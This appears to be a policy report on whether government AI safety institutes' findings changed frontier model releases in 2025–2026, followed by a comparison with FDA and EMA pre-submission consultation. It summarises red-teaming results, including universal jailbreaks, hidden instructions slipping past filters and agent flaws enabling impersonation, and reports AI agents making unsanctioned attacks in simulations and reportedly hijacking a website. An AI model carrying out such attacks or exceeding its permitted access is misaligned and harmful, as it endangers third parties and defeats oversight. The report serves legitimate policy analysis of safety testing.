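AISI's August report on its own incident is the best available test of these arguments. AISI published it a week after discovering the problem, named the models responsible and admitted its own mistakes. OpenAI could then publicly challenge AISI's account of the agents' instructions, and readers could assess the disagreement. None of this required AISI to publish a working attack or a developer's trade secrets.

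*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026 and that company officials knew about it for weeks before the public did.

Disclosure hurt AISI by giving developers a documented reason to question its security. But private evaluators also had failures that summer, so the tighter terms that followed were probably a response more to the failures than to the publicity. The episode weakens the case for keeping model behavior secret but has little effect on the case for protecting technical details. It is less useful as evidence about unreleased models, because customers were already using both models AISI named.

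### Which findings need to stay secret

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some kinds of findings than for others. The sorting below is a judgement, and neither government follows it as a rule.

| Kind of finding | Best reason for secrecy | How long it lasts | What an evaluator could still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreak or software attack | Others could copy it | At least until the developer fixes the weakness | That testers succeeded, and how long it took |
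| Details that would help someone make a weapon | They help attackers and may reveal intelligence | Indefinitely | An overall judgement of the risk |
| Design of filters or training methods | Competitors could copy them | Years, in some cases | Whether the safeguards held |
| General ability scores | They reveal an unannounced product | Until launch | Scores, comparisons and margins of error |
| Unsanctioned behaviour | Early results may change with the next version | Until launch | Counts, examples and test conditions |
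| Dates of access, version tested and tests not completed | They reveal launch plans | Until launch | All of it |
| Procedure for government review | Exact thresholds may invite gaming | As long as the threshold applies | Who reviews a model, for how long and by what steps |

The case for continued secrecy is weakest for the last two rows, which cover much of what is still missing from the public record. An evaluator could publish the dates, the version and a list of unfinished tests on launch day, even if the full findings took another month. Agreeing on this before testing starts would also help the developer, because neither side would yet know whether the results would be embarrassing.

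## Whether findings changed releases

No government institute's finding is publicly known to have stopped the release of an AI model. Institutes have found flaws that developers then fixed, and one of their findings led Anthropic to rebuild part of its safeguards. In the known cases where a new model was delayed or released to fewer customers, either the company acted on its own judgement or the White House intervened without publishing any test result.

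A developer can respond to a finding by fixing a single flaw, redesigning its safeguards, delaying the release, limiting it to fewer users, or making no change that outsiders can see. The table sorts the main documented cases by response. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own posts, such as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has a separate label because Anthropic had already released it when the government acted.

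| Outcome | Model or safeguard | Finding | Action | Dates | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed | ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws, found by CAISI | OpenAI fixed both within one business day | July 2025; exact days — | OpenAI |
| Flaw fixed | Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen reports from AISI | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to filters | May to August 2025 | OpenAI |
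| Flaw fixed | Anthropic's jailbreak filters | Weakness to hidden instructions, found by government testers | Anthropic patched it | By September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Safeguards redesigned | Anthropic's jailbreak filters | A jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests, found by government testers | Anthropic restructured the safeguards | By September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Release narrowed | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own view of the model's hacking abilities | Selected organisations only | April 2026 | Anthropic |
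| Release delayed and narrowed | GPT-5.6 Sol | None published; the administration made a request | About 20 approved customers first | 26 June 2026 | O'Brien |
| Withdrawn after release | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way past Fable 5's safeguards, found by Amazon researchers | Suspension for all customers, then a new filter | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| No visible change | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations, found by AISI | None known | Release 3 September, report 28 September 2026 | AISI |

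### Flaws that the institutes found in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and AISI. The clearest case of a finding that led to a fix involved ChatGPT Agent, in which OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless, but on further analysis it found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

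OpenAI fixed the flaws so quickly that it is hard to credit anyone but CAISI with prompting the repair. OpenAI might eventually have found them itself, but they were easy to dismiss, as CAISI's initial assessment suggests. The finding did not affect the release, however, because CAISI attacked the version that customers were already using.

AISI worked on a different problem, the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's products to make biological weapons. Between May and August it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led engineers to change the product, some exposed faults in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some led the company to train its filters further. AISI also found errors in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without setting off the moderation system. OpenAI then measured its monitors against a set of universal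 jailbreaks that AISI had discovered. (A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unblocks only a specific kind.)

OpenAI gave no repair times for these reports and did not say how many it had fully resolved. It also did not separate the repairs it made before launching ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August from those it made afterwards. The two teams worked in rounds, with AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it and AISI attacking again, so some repairs were probably in place at launch. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger over the period.

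Anthropic's account covers its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before Anthropic released them. Anthropic gives five examples of what government testers found or built:

- Hidden instructions could get past early versions of the filters. Anthropic patched this.
- A sophisticated universal jailbreak evaded the standard detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.
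- The filters missed some requests that testers had disguised. Anthropic improved its detection.
- Other universal jailbreaks exploited blind spots specific to Anthropic's defences. Anthropic made targeted changes to the filters.
- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September, Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards.

The restructuring is the most significant of these, since companies do not usually redesign a defence to fix a minor fault. But Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws or say how long repairs took. It said only that testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, and that it was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. It is unclear from this whether Anthropic delayed any launch to make a repair.

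The institutes confirmed both accounts without adding to them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. An institute would be unlikely to endorse a description it knew to be false, so these confirmations have some value. But all the details come from the developers, who chose which flaws to describe.

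### What the institutes found in 2026

The 2026 record contains more test results and fewer fixes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards, its behaviour and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic concluded from all its evidence that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, but no tester had found one by the launch on 9 June.

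That decision was defensible because partial progress towards a jailbreak is weaker evidence than a working one. With another two weeks, AISI might have finished the attack or failed, which would have given Anthropic much better grounds for confidence.

OpenAI attributed Astra's stronger protections to its own framework, and no public account connects them with the attacks in AISI's simulations. AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, so it had no chance to influence that launch.

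AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview show how little can be inferred from timing. On 13 May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of the model. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the checkpoint completed one of AISI's simulated networks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with its strongest safeguards yet. It later said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. AISI's report could have prompted that increase, but Anthropic had been warning about the same abilities since April and does not mention the report as a reason for moving the staff.

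Companies also change safeguards for reasons not connected to any known government test. Fable 5 launched with filters to stop people from using it to develop competing frontier models. Two days later, Anthropic's system card recorded a change in how those filters behaved. The card's list of changes does not link this one to an outside evaluator.

### Limits that Anthropic set itself

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, who defend computer networks or maintain important software. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, the company said then that the model was too dangerous to release publicly and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company's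 position in April was that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic's own judgement is the best explanation for the restriction. AISI's published results on the newer checkpoint came a month later, so they cannot have caused it. Government testers may have given private advice before April, since Anthropic had worked with them for nearly two years, but the company did not cite any.

Anthropic seems to have influenced the government more than the reverse. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, and that the White House was considering an executive order. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave a similar account on a podcast that O'Brien quoted, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically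 said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks often criticizes Anthropic, but he and the company largely agree about what happened.

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The stated reason again concerned the company's own safeguards. The institutes had spent two years finding weaknesses in those filters, and their work may have contributed to Anthropic's doubts, but the announcement is not evidence that a particular government finding caused the pause.

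### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, for Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total in the preceding weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

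On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

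The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Customers lost access by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

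This was compulsion after release rather than consultation before it. The finding came from a private company, Amazon, although a source told Politico that the government had asked it for feedback on the model. Officials acted on the finding three days after the model's public release, when the scheduled government tests were over, and they used a power unrelated to the testing agreements. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this with chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

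The two sides disagree about what happened on the Friday. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and could have avoided the directive by taking the report seriously. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have spent hours asking without explaining much, and Anthropic may have refused because it had seen nothing that seemed to justify a recall.

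The public technical evidence favours Anthropic. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration code. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, saw Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien.

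Officials may have known something that these specialists did not. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. Outsiders have not seen a good reason for the directive, but they can't rule one out without the government's evidence.

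### How the models came back

Talks began over the weekend. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part in a meeting on Monday 15 June. Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

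The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 before Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were than if they thought Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

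On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the directive, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

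CAISI's verdict on the safeguards may have helped end the suspension. If so, the only institute finding known to have played a part in this episode worked in favour of release. But the letter, as reported, is based on Anthropic's promises, and nobody has published what CAISI told the department.

The directive also changed later consultation. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also offered technical staff to work with the evaluators and significant computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work. The commitments were legally voluntary, but Anthropic made them after losing its two newest products for more than two weeks, and Bove pointed out that open hostility with the administration could also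 have obstructed the company's planned stock market listing.

Part of the dispute arose because developers and governments have no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
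- how easily other people could discover it

The Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's evidence is right that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic drafted the scale after the suspension and would benefit from it, so it is not a neutral standard yet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop it. If the government also accepted a version, officials and companies could at least argue about the same quantities.

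### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Gold Eagle programme

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, so its own tests did not require this restriction. It said it used an approved list because the administration had requested it, and chose stronger safeguards and a phased release because it was uncertain about the model's abilities. The request evidently determined who got the model, but OpenAI might have released it in stages anyway. Sobhan quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

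The request came with no government test result for the model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told reporters that officials were deciding company by company who would get the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which the government and companies look for and fix software vulnerabilities. CNBC reported on 17 July that it would also give the White House control over which companies could use new frontier models (carried by ChinaTechNews.com as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those in Daybreak, its similar cybersecurity programme. One of CNBC's two anonymous sources said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases of this kind.

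A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, that companies choose whether to take part in testing and meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the same disagreement the next day but relied on CNBC's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

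Other evidence mostly supports CNBC's sources. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 to American organisations "following the US government's approval" and was coordinating with the government on access for more partners. The earliest withheld message clearing partners is dated 25 June, the day before the limited releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An administration official also told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

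The official's denial may be narrowly accurate. Companies can decline to enter the framework, and the executive order describes the choice of partners as a joint decision by the developer and the government. But a company that enters seems to need clearance for its list of partners, and any company that stays out has seen what happened to Fable 5. The person who told Axios that the June directive had created "a de-facto licensing regime" also expected companies to avoid crossing the White House. Gold Eagle fits that prediction, at least for models with strong cyber abilities.

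Officials approving partners are also judging the customer, perhaps on ownership, nationality or importance to infrastructure, rather than acting on an evaluator's finding about the model. They could refuse a customer even if every test of the model had gone well. Companies know little about the criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and found widespread confusion about it.

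Narrowing a release also leaves organisations outside the list without the model's help in repairing their systems. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched the leading American models. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the US slowed itself down. This argument is stronger against long delays to general release than against giving defenders a head start of a few weeks.

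### Why cause is hard to show

Several teams usually attack the same safeguards at once. OpenAI's biological safeguards underwent more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and outside partners other than AISI also worked on them. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported one combined total for the hours spent by governments, private testers and its own staff. If two teams report similar weaknesses in the same week, the company may fix both with one change, and outsiders can't tell which report led to it.

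In a hypothetical case, a company's staff find 20 flaws in a new model and an institute finds 12, three of which the staff already knew about. The company fixes all 29 before launch. The institute deserves credit for at most nine of those fixes, and for fewer if the staff would have found some of the nine by launch day. Announcing that the company fixed all 12 flaws the institute found would give the institute too much credit, and reporting only the total of 29 would hide its contribution.

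The published cases are also a selective sample. Developers have good reason not to disclose flaws they haven't fixed, because attackers could use them, and less creditable reasons not to disclose warnings they ignored. The institutes need to show that their work is useful. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that testing by CAISI and AISI led to concrete improvements, and there is little reason to doubt it. But readers can't calculate how often findings lead to changes if they see only the successes.

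Release decisions are even harder to trace because developers make them in private. Outsiders notice a delay only if they knew the original date. A company might have postponed a model by a week because AISI found a serious jailbreak, then launched it without mentioning the jailbreak or the original date. The lack of a public case in which an institute's finding stopped or delayed a release therefore doesn't prove that there have been none. But there have probably not been many, because the institutes get little time with models before launch.

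A lack of visible change is also ambiguous, because the developer may have judged the finding minor, disagreed with it, fixed the problem quietly or ignored it. Any of these could have happened with Astra.

### A record that would settle it

A log kept jointly by the developer and the institute would answer most of these questions. Before testing began, the developer would record its planned release date, intended customers and expected safeguards. Without this baseline, even a complete list of findings could not show whether the plan changed.

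For each finding, the log would list the version tested, the date of the report, how serious each side considered the flaw, and whether the developer already knew about it. Developers could support that last entry with little extra work, because some of the necessary documents exist. Anthropic already gives government testers a list of known vulnerabilities, so the two sides could compare each new finding with the list as it stood on the day testing started.

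The developer would add to the log what it did and when, or why it chose to do nothing. The institute would retest the repaired version and record whether the repair worked. Both would remove the details of attacks and publish the log at launch, delaying entries on any flaw that was still dangerous. OpenAI has proposed that outside evaluations disclose the system tested, the tools available to it, the testers' methods and resources, and the checks on the results. These disclosures would help readers judge a test, but they leave out the developer's response.

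For cases of government pressure, the record should also include who made the request or order, under what legal power, and on what evidence. Officials could give classified evidence to the relevant committees of Congress and publish the rest. For Gold Eagle, customers' names may be trade secrets, but the total numbers of partners proposed, cleared and refused are not. If developers had proposed 300 partners and officials had cleared all of them, the approval would be close to a formality. If officials had refused 100, they would be deciding much of the release.

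## How drug and device makers consult regulators before applying

Medicine regulators already keep dated records of what a company asked, what they answered and what both sides agreed. Drug and device makers can start these consultations years before they apply to sell a product. In the United States, they consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, drug makers consult the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which later recommends to the European Commission whether to approve the drug.

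Companies consult regulators early because mistakes in a trial are expensive. A drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 is used to find a suitable dose and first signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests the drug in large trials meant to support approval. A company that measures the wrong outcome in phase 3 may have to run the trial again.

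### Six kinds of meeting about a drug

The FDA finalised its current guidance on drug meetings, *Formal Meetings Between the FDA and Sponsors or Applicants of PDUFA Products* (FDA, 2026), in August 2026. It replaced a draft from 2023. According to RAPS (2026), the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the final version has more examples and clearer rules for the newest meeting types. The deadlines are goals that the FDA negotiated with industry as part of a law on user fees, and a company can't enforce them in court. The FDA offers six types of meeting:

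- Type A meetings are for a development programme that has stalled or an important safety issue. A company can request one after the FDA has halted a trial or refused an application.
- Type B meetings come at milestones, such as before the first human trial or shortly before an application.
- Type B (end of phase) meetings mostly take place after phase 2, before the company commits itself to phase 3.
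- Type C meetings cover other questions, including whether a new biological marker can stand in for a benefit that patients would notice.
- Type D meetings deal with one or two narrow topics that need no more than three FDA disciplines or divisions.
- INTERACT meetings give early advice on unusual products, before the company is ready to discuss its first human trial.

The FDA can turn down a meeting request, but it has to give a substantive reason in writing. For example, it will probably refuse an end-of-phase-2 meeting if the company can't supply a summary of its phase 2 results. It generally grants only one of each Type B meeting per planned application, so a company that asks too early may waste the meeting.

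### From the request to the official minutes

The company's request gives the purpose of the meeting, an agenda, the attendees and a list of precise questions. The FDA recommends no more than ten questions, including sub-questions. The agency then decides whether to meet in person, by video or by telephone, or to send only written answers. It replaces an end-of-phase-2 meeting with written answers only if the company asked for them.

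The company also prepares a briefing package, which summarises its results and plans. The FDA generally doesn't want full study reports at this stage, but it does want numbers, and warns companies that calling a result "significant" is not enough. Companies should also point out known difficulties, such as relying on a single trial. Before phase 3, the package covers results on dose, safety and benefit, and the design of the planned trials.

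FDA staff discuss the package among themselves and send preliminary answers two to five days before the meeting. If these resolve all the company's questions, it can ask to cancel the meeting, and the preliminary answers become the official record. The FDA advises against cancelling milestone meetings too readily, because its staff may want to raise problems that the company didn't ask about. If the company responds to the preliminary answers with new data, the FDA may decline to comment on the data and ask for a new request.

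An FDA official chairs the meeting, and nobody may record it. Usually the company sums up aloud what the two sides agreed, so that they can clear up misunderstandings while everyone is present. The FDA then has 30 days to send official minutes, which list agreements, disagreements, open issues and next steps. If the company objects to the minutes, the FDA either confirms them or adds a correction that also notes any remaining objections. The company has 20 days to ask what a piece of advice means, and the FDA has another 20 to answer. None of this covers informal contacts between officials and companies, which became an issue with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm.

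Under an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 312.47, the agency presumes that a study is adequate in objective and design if it follows an agreement reached at an end-of-phase-2 meeting, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. The presumption does not cover the study's results. The company may run a different trial, but it then loses the presumption.

### Device makers and the Q-Submission programme

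Device makers use a separate system, which the FDA describes in *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2025). The FDA still listed this May 2025 guidance as final in September 2026. The FDA calls these exchanges "Q-Submissions". The most relevant kind here is the Pre-Submission, in which a company asks for advice before it applies. Companies can also ask how to fix problems that have put an application on hold, ask the FDA to decide how risky a planned study is, or hold an informational meeting at which officials mostly listen.

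A Pre-Submission always leads to written feedback, and the company can also ask for a meeting. The FDA finds that the most effective requests typically have no more than seven to ten questions, on no more than four substantial topics. It will say whether a proposed animal study is suitable, but it won't design the study or promise to approve the device. It also won't review finished data in advance, although a company can ask for help interpreting a puzzling preliminary result. The FDA estimates that a Q-Submission takes an average of 137 hours to prepare.

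For devices, the company drafts the minutes and sends them to the FDA within 15 days. The FDA can edit them, and the version it approves is the official record. If the two sides still disagree after a call, the final version records the disagreement. Having the company draft the minutes saves the agency work but lets the company choose the first wording.

The FDA intends to stand by its feedback if the later application matches what the company described. It can change its advice if new evidence or a change in the device or medical practice raises an important new issue of safety or effectiveness. Staff must then document the reason and get a manager's agreement. The company can ignore the advice but should explain why in its application. If the study hasn't started within a year of the feedback, the FDA recommends that the company check whether the advice on its design still applies. The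 FDA's silence on an issue doesn't mean it agrees, because staff concentrate on the questions asked and may raise other problems later.

Device makers can also use a Pre-Submission to prepare a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes they expect to make after the device is on the market. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as they stay within the plan's limits.

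### Scientific advice in Europe

The EMA conducts its procedure mostly in writing. According to *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (EMA, 2025), two coordinators from an expert working party each report on the company's questions. The working party discusses their reports around day 30. The working party may invite the company to a meeting if it disagrees with the plan, if the reviewers disagree with one another or if it needs more information. Otherwise, the company gets a final letter around day 40.

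The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which adopts this letter, also evaluates the later application. The European Ombudsman has examined this overlap. The EMA appoints the coordinators for the advice and for the application independently, but the same person can still do both jobs.

The EMA's advice binds neither the agency nor the company. But the EMA considers how closely the company followed it, and the company has to justify any departure in its application. If the science changes after a company receives early advice, the EMA recommends asking again.

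The EMA tries to keep advice separate from evaluation by answering only questions about future work. For example, according to an EMA presentation for small companies, a company may ask whether a planned study is adequate to support approval but not whether its phase 3 results are adequate, because answering that would mean assessing the application before receiving it.

If the company attends a meeting, it writes minutes within two working days, but the working party doesn't endorse them. The EMA's letter is the authoritative record of its advice. Companies can also consult the EMA and the FDA in parallel. The two agencies then exchange views, but each gives its own advice.

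Demand for advice is growing. The EMA started 479 advice procedures in the first half of 2026, up from 385 in the same period of 2025. Discussion meetings, however, have become much rarer since 2018. In August 2026 the agency published *Guidance on the revised Pre-Submission Interactions model* (EMA, 2026), which describes a voluntary pilot of earlier and fuller talks before a company applies.

### The deadlines

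The table gives the American deadlines in force in 2026 and the European timetable from March 2025. All figures are in calendar days and run from the date the regulator receives the request, unless otherwise noted. A dash means the procedure has no such step.

| Procedure | Reply to request | Full package due | Written response before meeting | Meeting or final written answer | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
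| FDA Type A | 14 days | With request | 2 days before | 30 days | 30 days after meeting |
| FDA Type B | 21 days | 30 days before meeting | 2 days before | 60 days | 30 days after meeting |
| FDA Type B (end of phase) | 14 days | 50 days before meeting | 5 days before | 70 days | 30 days after meeting |
| FDA Type C | 21 days | 47 days before meeting; with request for a new surrogate endpoint | 5 days before | 75 days | 30 days after meeting |
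| FDA Type D | 14 days | With request | 5 days before | 50 days | 30 days after meeting |
| FDA INTERACT | 21 days | With request | 5 days before | 75 days | Annotated answers, 30 days after meeting |
| Device Pre-Submission with meeting | 15 days | With request | 5 days before, and by day 70 | Usually day 70 to 75 | Company drafts in 15 days; FDA returns any edits within 30 |
| Device Pre-Submission, written only | 15 days | With request | — | 70 days | The written answer |
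| Device application on hold | — | With request | — | 21 days if the company asks within 60 days of the FDA's letter, otherwise 70 | Written answer or minutes |
| EMA advice without meeting | Before day 0 | Before day 0 | — | About day 40 | Advice letter |
| EMA advice with meeting | Before day 0 | Before day 0 | List of issues, about day 30 | Meeting about day 60 | Advice letter, about day 70 |

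The European figures understate the total time because the EMA starts counting days only after it has checked the package. A company submits its draft about 20 days before the count starts, or about 45 days before if it wants a preparatory meeting, so the whole process takes about 60 to 115 days.

### One question from phase 2 to approval

Suppose a company is developing a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. In phase 2, treated patients walked farther than patients on a placebo. For phase 3, the company wants to measure how far patients can walk in six minutes after 24 weeks of treatment. This would be the trial's primary endpoint, the main result used to judge whether the trial succeeded. The company asks the FDA whether the endpoint is acceptable for a trial meant to support approval.

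- **Day 0:** The company requests an end-of-phase-2 meeting.
- **Day 14:** The FDA agrees and sets the meeting for day 70.
- **Day 20:** The company sends its briefing package, including the phase 2 results and the phase 3 design.
- **Day 65:** The FDA's preliminary answer accepts walking distance but asks for 52 weeks of treatment, because the disease progresses slowly.
- **Day 68:** The company confirms that it still wants to discuss the length of the trial.
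- **Day 70:** At the meeting the two sides settle on 48 weeks. They don't agree on how much farther patients would have to walk for the benefit to matter.
- **Day 100:** The FDA's minutes record the agreement on the endpoint and the trial's length, and the disagreement about the size of the benefit.

The company then asks how to count patients who drop out early. The FDA treats this as a new issue rather than a clarification, so the company requests a Type D meeting, which should take place within 50 days.

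Two years later, the trial is over. Treated patients walked an average of 12 metres farther than those on a placebo, a statistically significant difference. The company holds another meeting to discuss what its application should contain, then submits it with a reference to the earlier minutes.

The reviewers now have little basis for objecting that the company should have measured something else. They can still decide that 12 metres is too small a benefit, since the minutes left that question open, or that the side effects are too severe. If the company had shortened the trial to 24 weeks to save money, it would have had to defend that choice without the presumption in its favour. If other research had meanwhile shown that walking distance was a poor measure of this disease, the FDA could have reconsidered the endpoint.

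If the company had wanted to rely on a blood marker that had never served as the main basis for an approval, it would have started differently, by asking for a Type C meeting and sending the full package with its request.

### Special protocol assessment

A company that wants a firmer commitment can ask for a special protocol assessment. It sends the FDA the trial's full protocol, or detailed plan, before the trial starts. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days. If the FDA doesn't agree to the plan, the company can request a Type A meeting.

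If the FDA does agree, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to change the agreement after the trial begins only with the company's written consent or through a written decision by the director of the reviewing division. To make that decision, the director must find that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective, came to light after testing began.

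Vascepa, a heart drug made from fish oil, shows how this exception works. The FDA had agreed to a trial testing whether the drug lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in certain patients already taking statins. The trial succeeded, but in October 2013 the FDA withdrew its agreement because studies of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks. The manufacturer, Amarin, won approval for a wider use only in December 2019, after a longer trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events.

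Amarin had done what the FDA agreed to and still lost years, but the alternative was for the FDA to approve a use based on a measure it no longer trusted. Agreement in advance protects a company from changes in regulators' preferences but not from new evidence.

### Whether advice improves the chance of approval

Regulators refuse applications often enough that good advice is valuable. Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012 (*JAMA*, 2014). The FDA approved 151 of them in the first review cycle. Of the other 151, 20 had endpoints that didn't adequately reflect a meaningful benefit to patients, and 24 left doubts about the right dose.

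An end-of-phase-2 meeting is supposed to catch these problems. But these figures don't compare companies that had met the FDA with companies that hadn't, so they show only what meetings might prevent.

The European evidence is more direct. *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies*, a systematic review, cites an analysis by Hofer and colleagues of applications from 2008 to 2012. The EU approved 85% of applications from companies that had received and followed early EMA advice, compared with 41% from companies that had not. The second group probably consists of companies that received advice but didn't follow it, though the review's wording could also include companies that never asked for it. The review doesn't give the number of applications, so the precision of these percentages is unclear.

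A gap of 44 percentage points is large, but well-prepared companies may be more likely both to follow advice and to succeed anyway. In a made-up group of 200 applications, half come from well-prepared companies, which win approval 90% of the time, and half from poorly prepared companies, which win it 40% of the time, whether or not they follow the advice. If 80 of the well-prepared companies and 20 of the others follow it, the approval rate is 80% among followers and 50% among the rest, a 30-point gap even though the advice has no effect.

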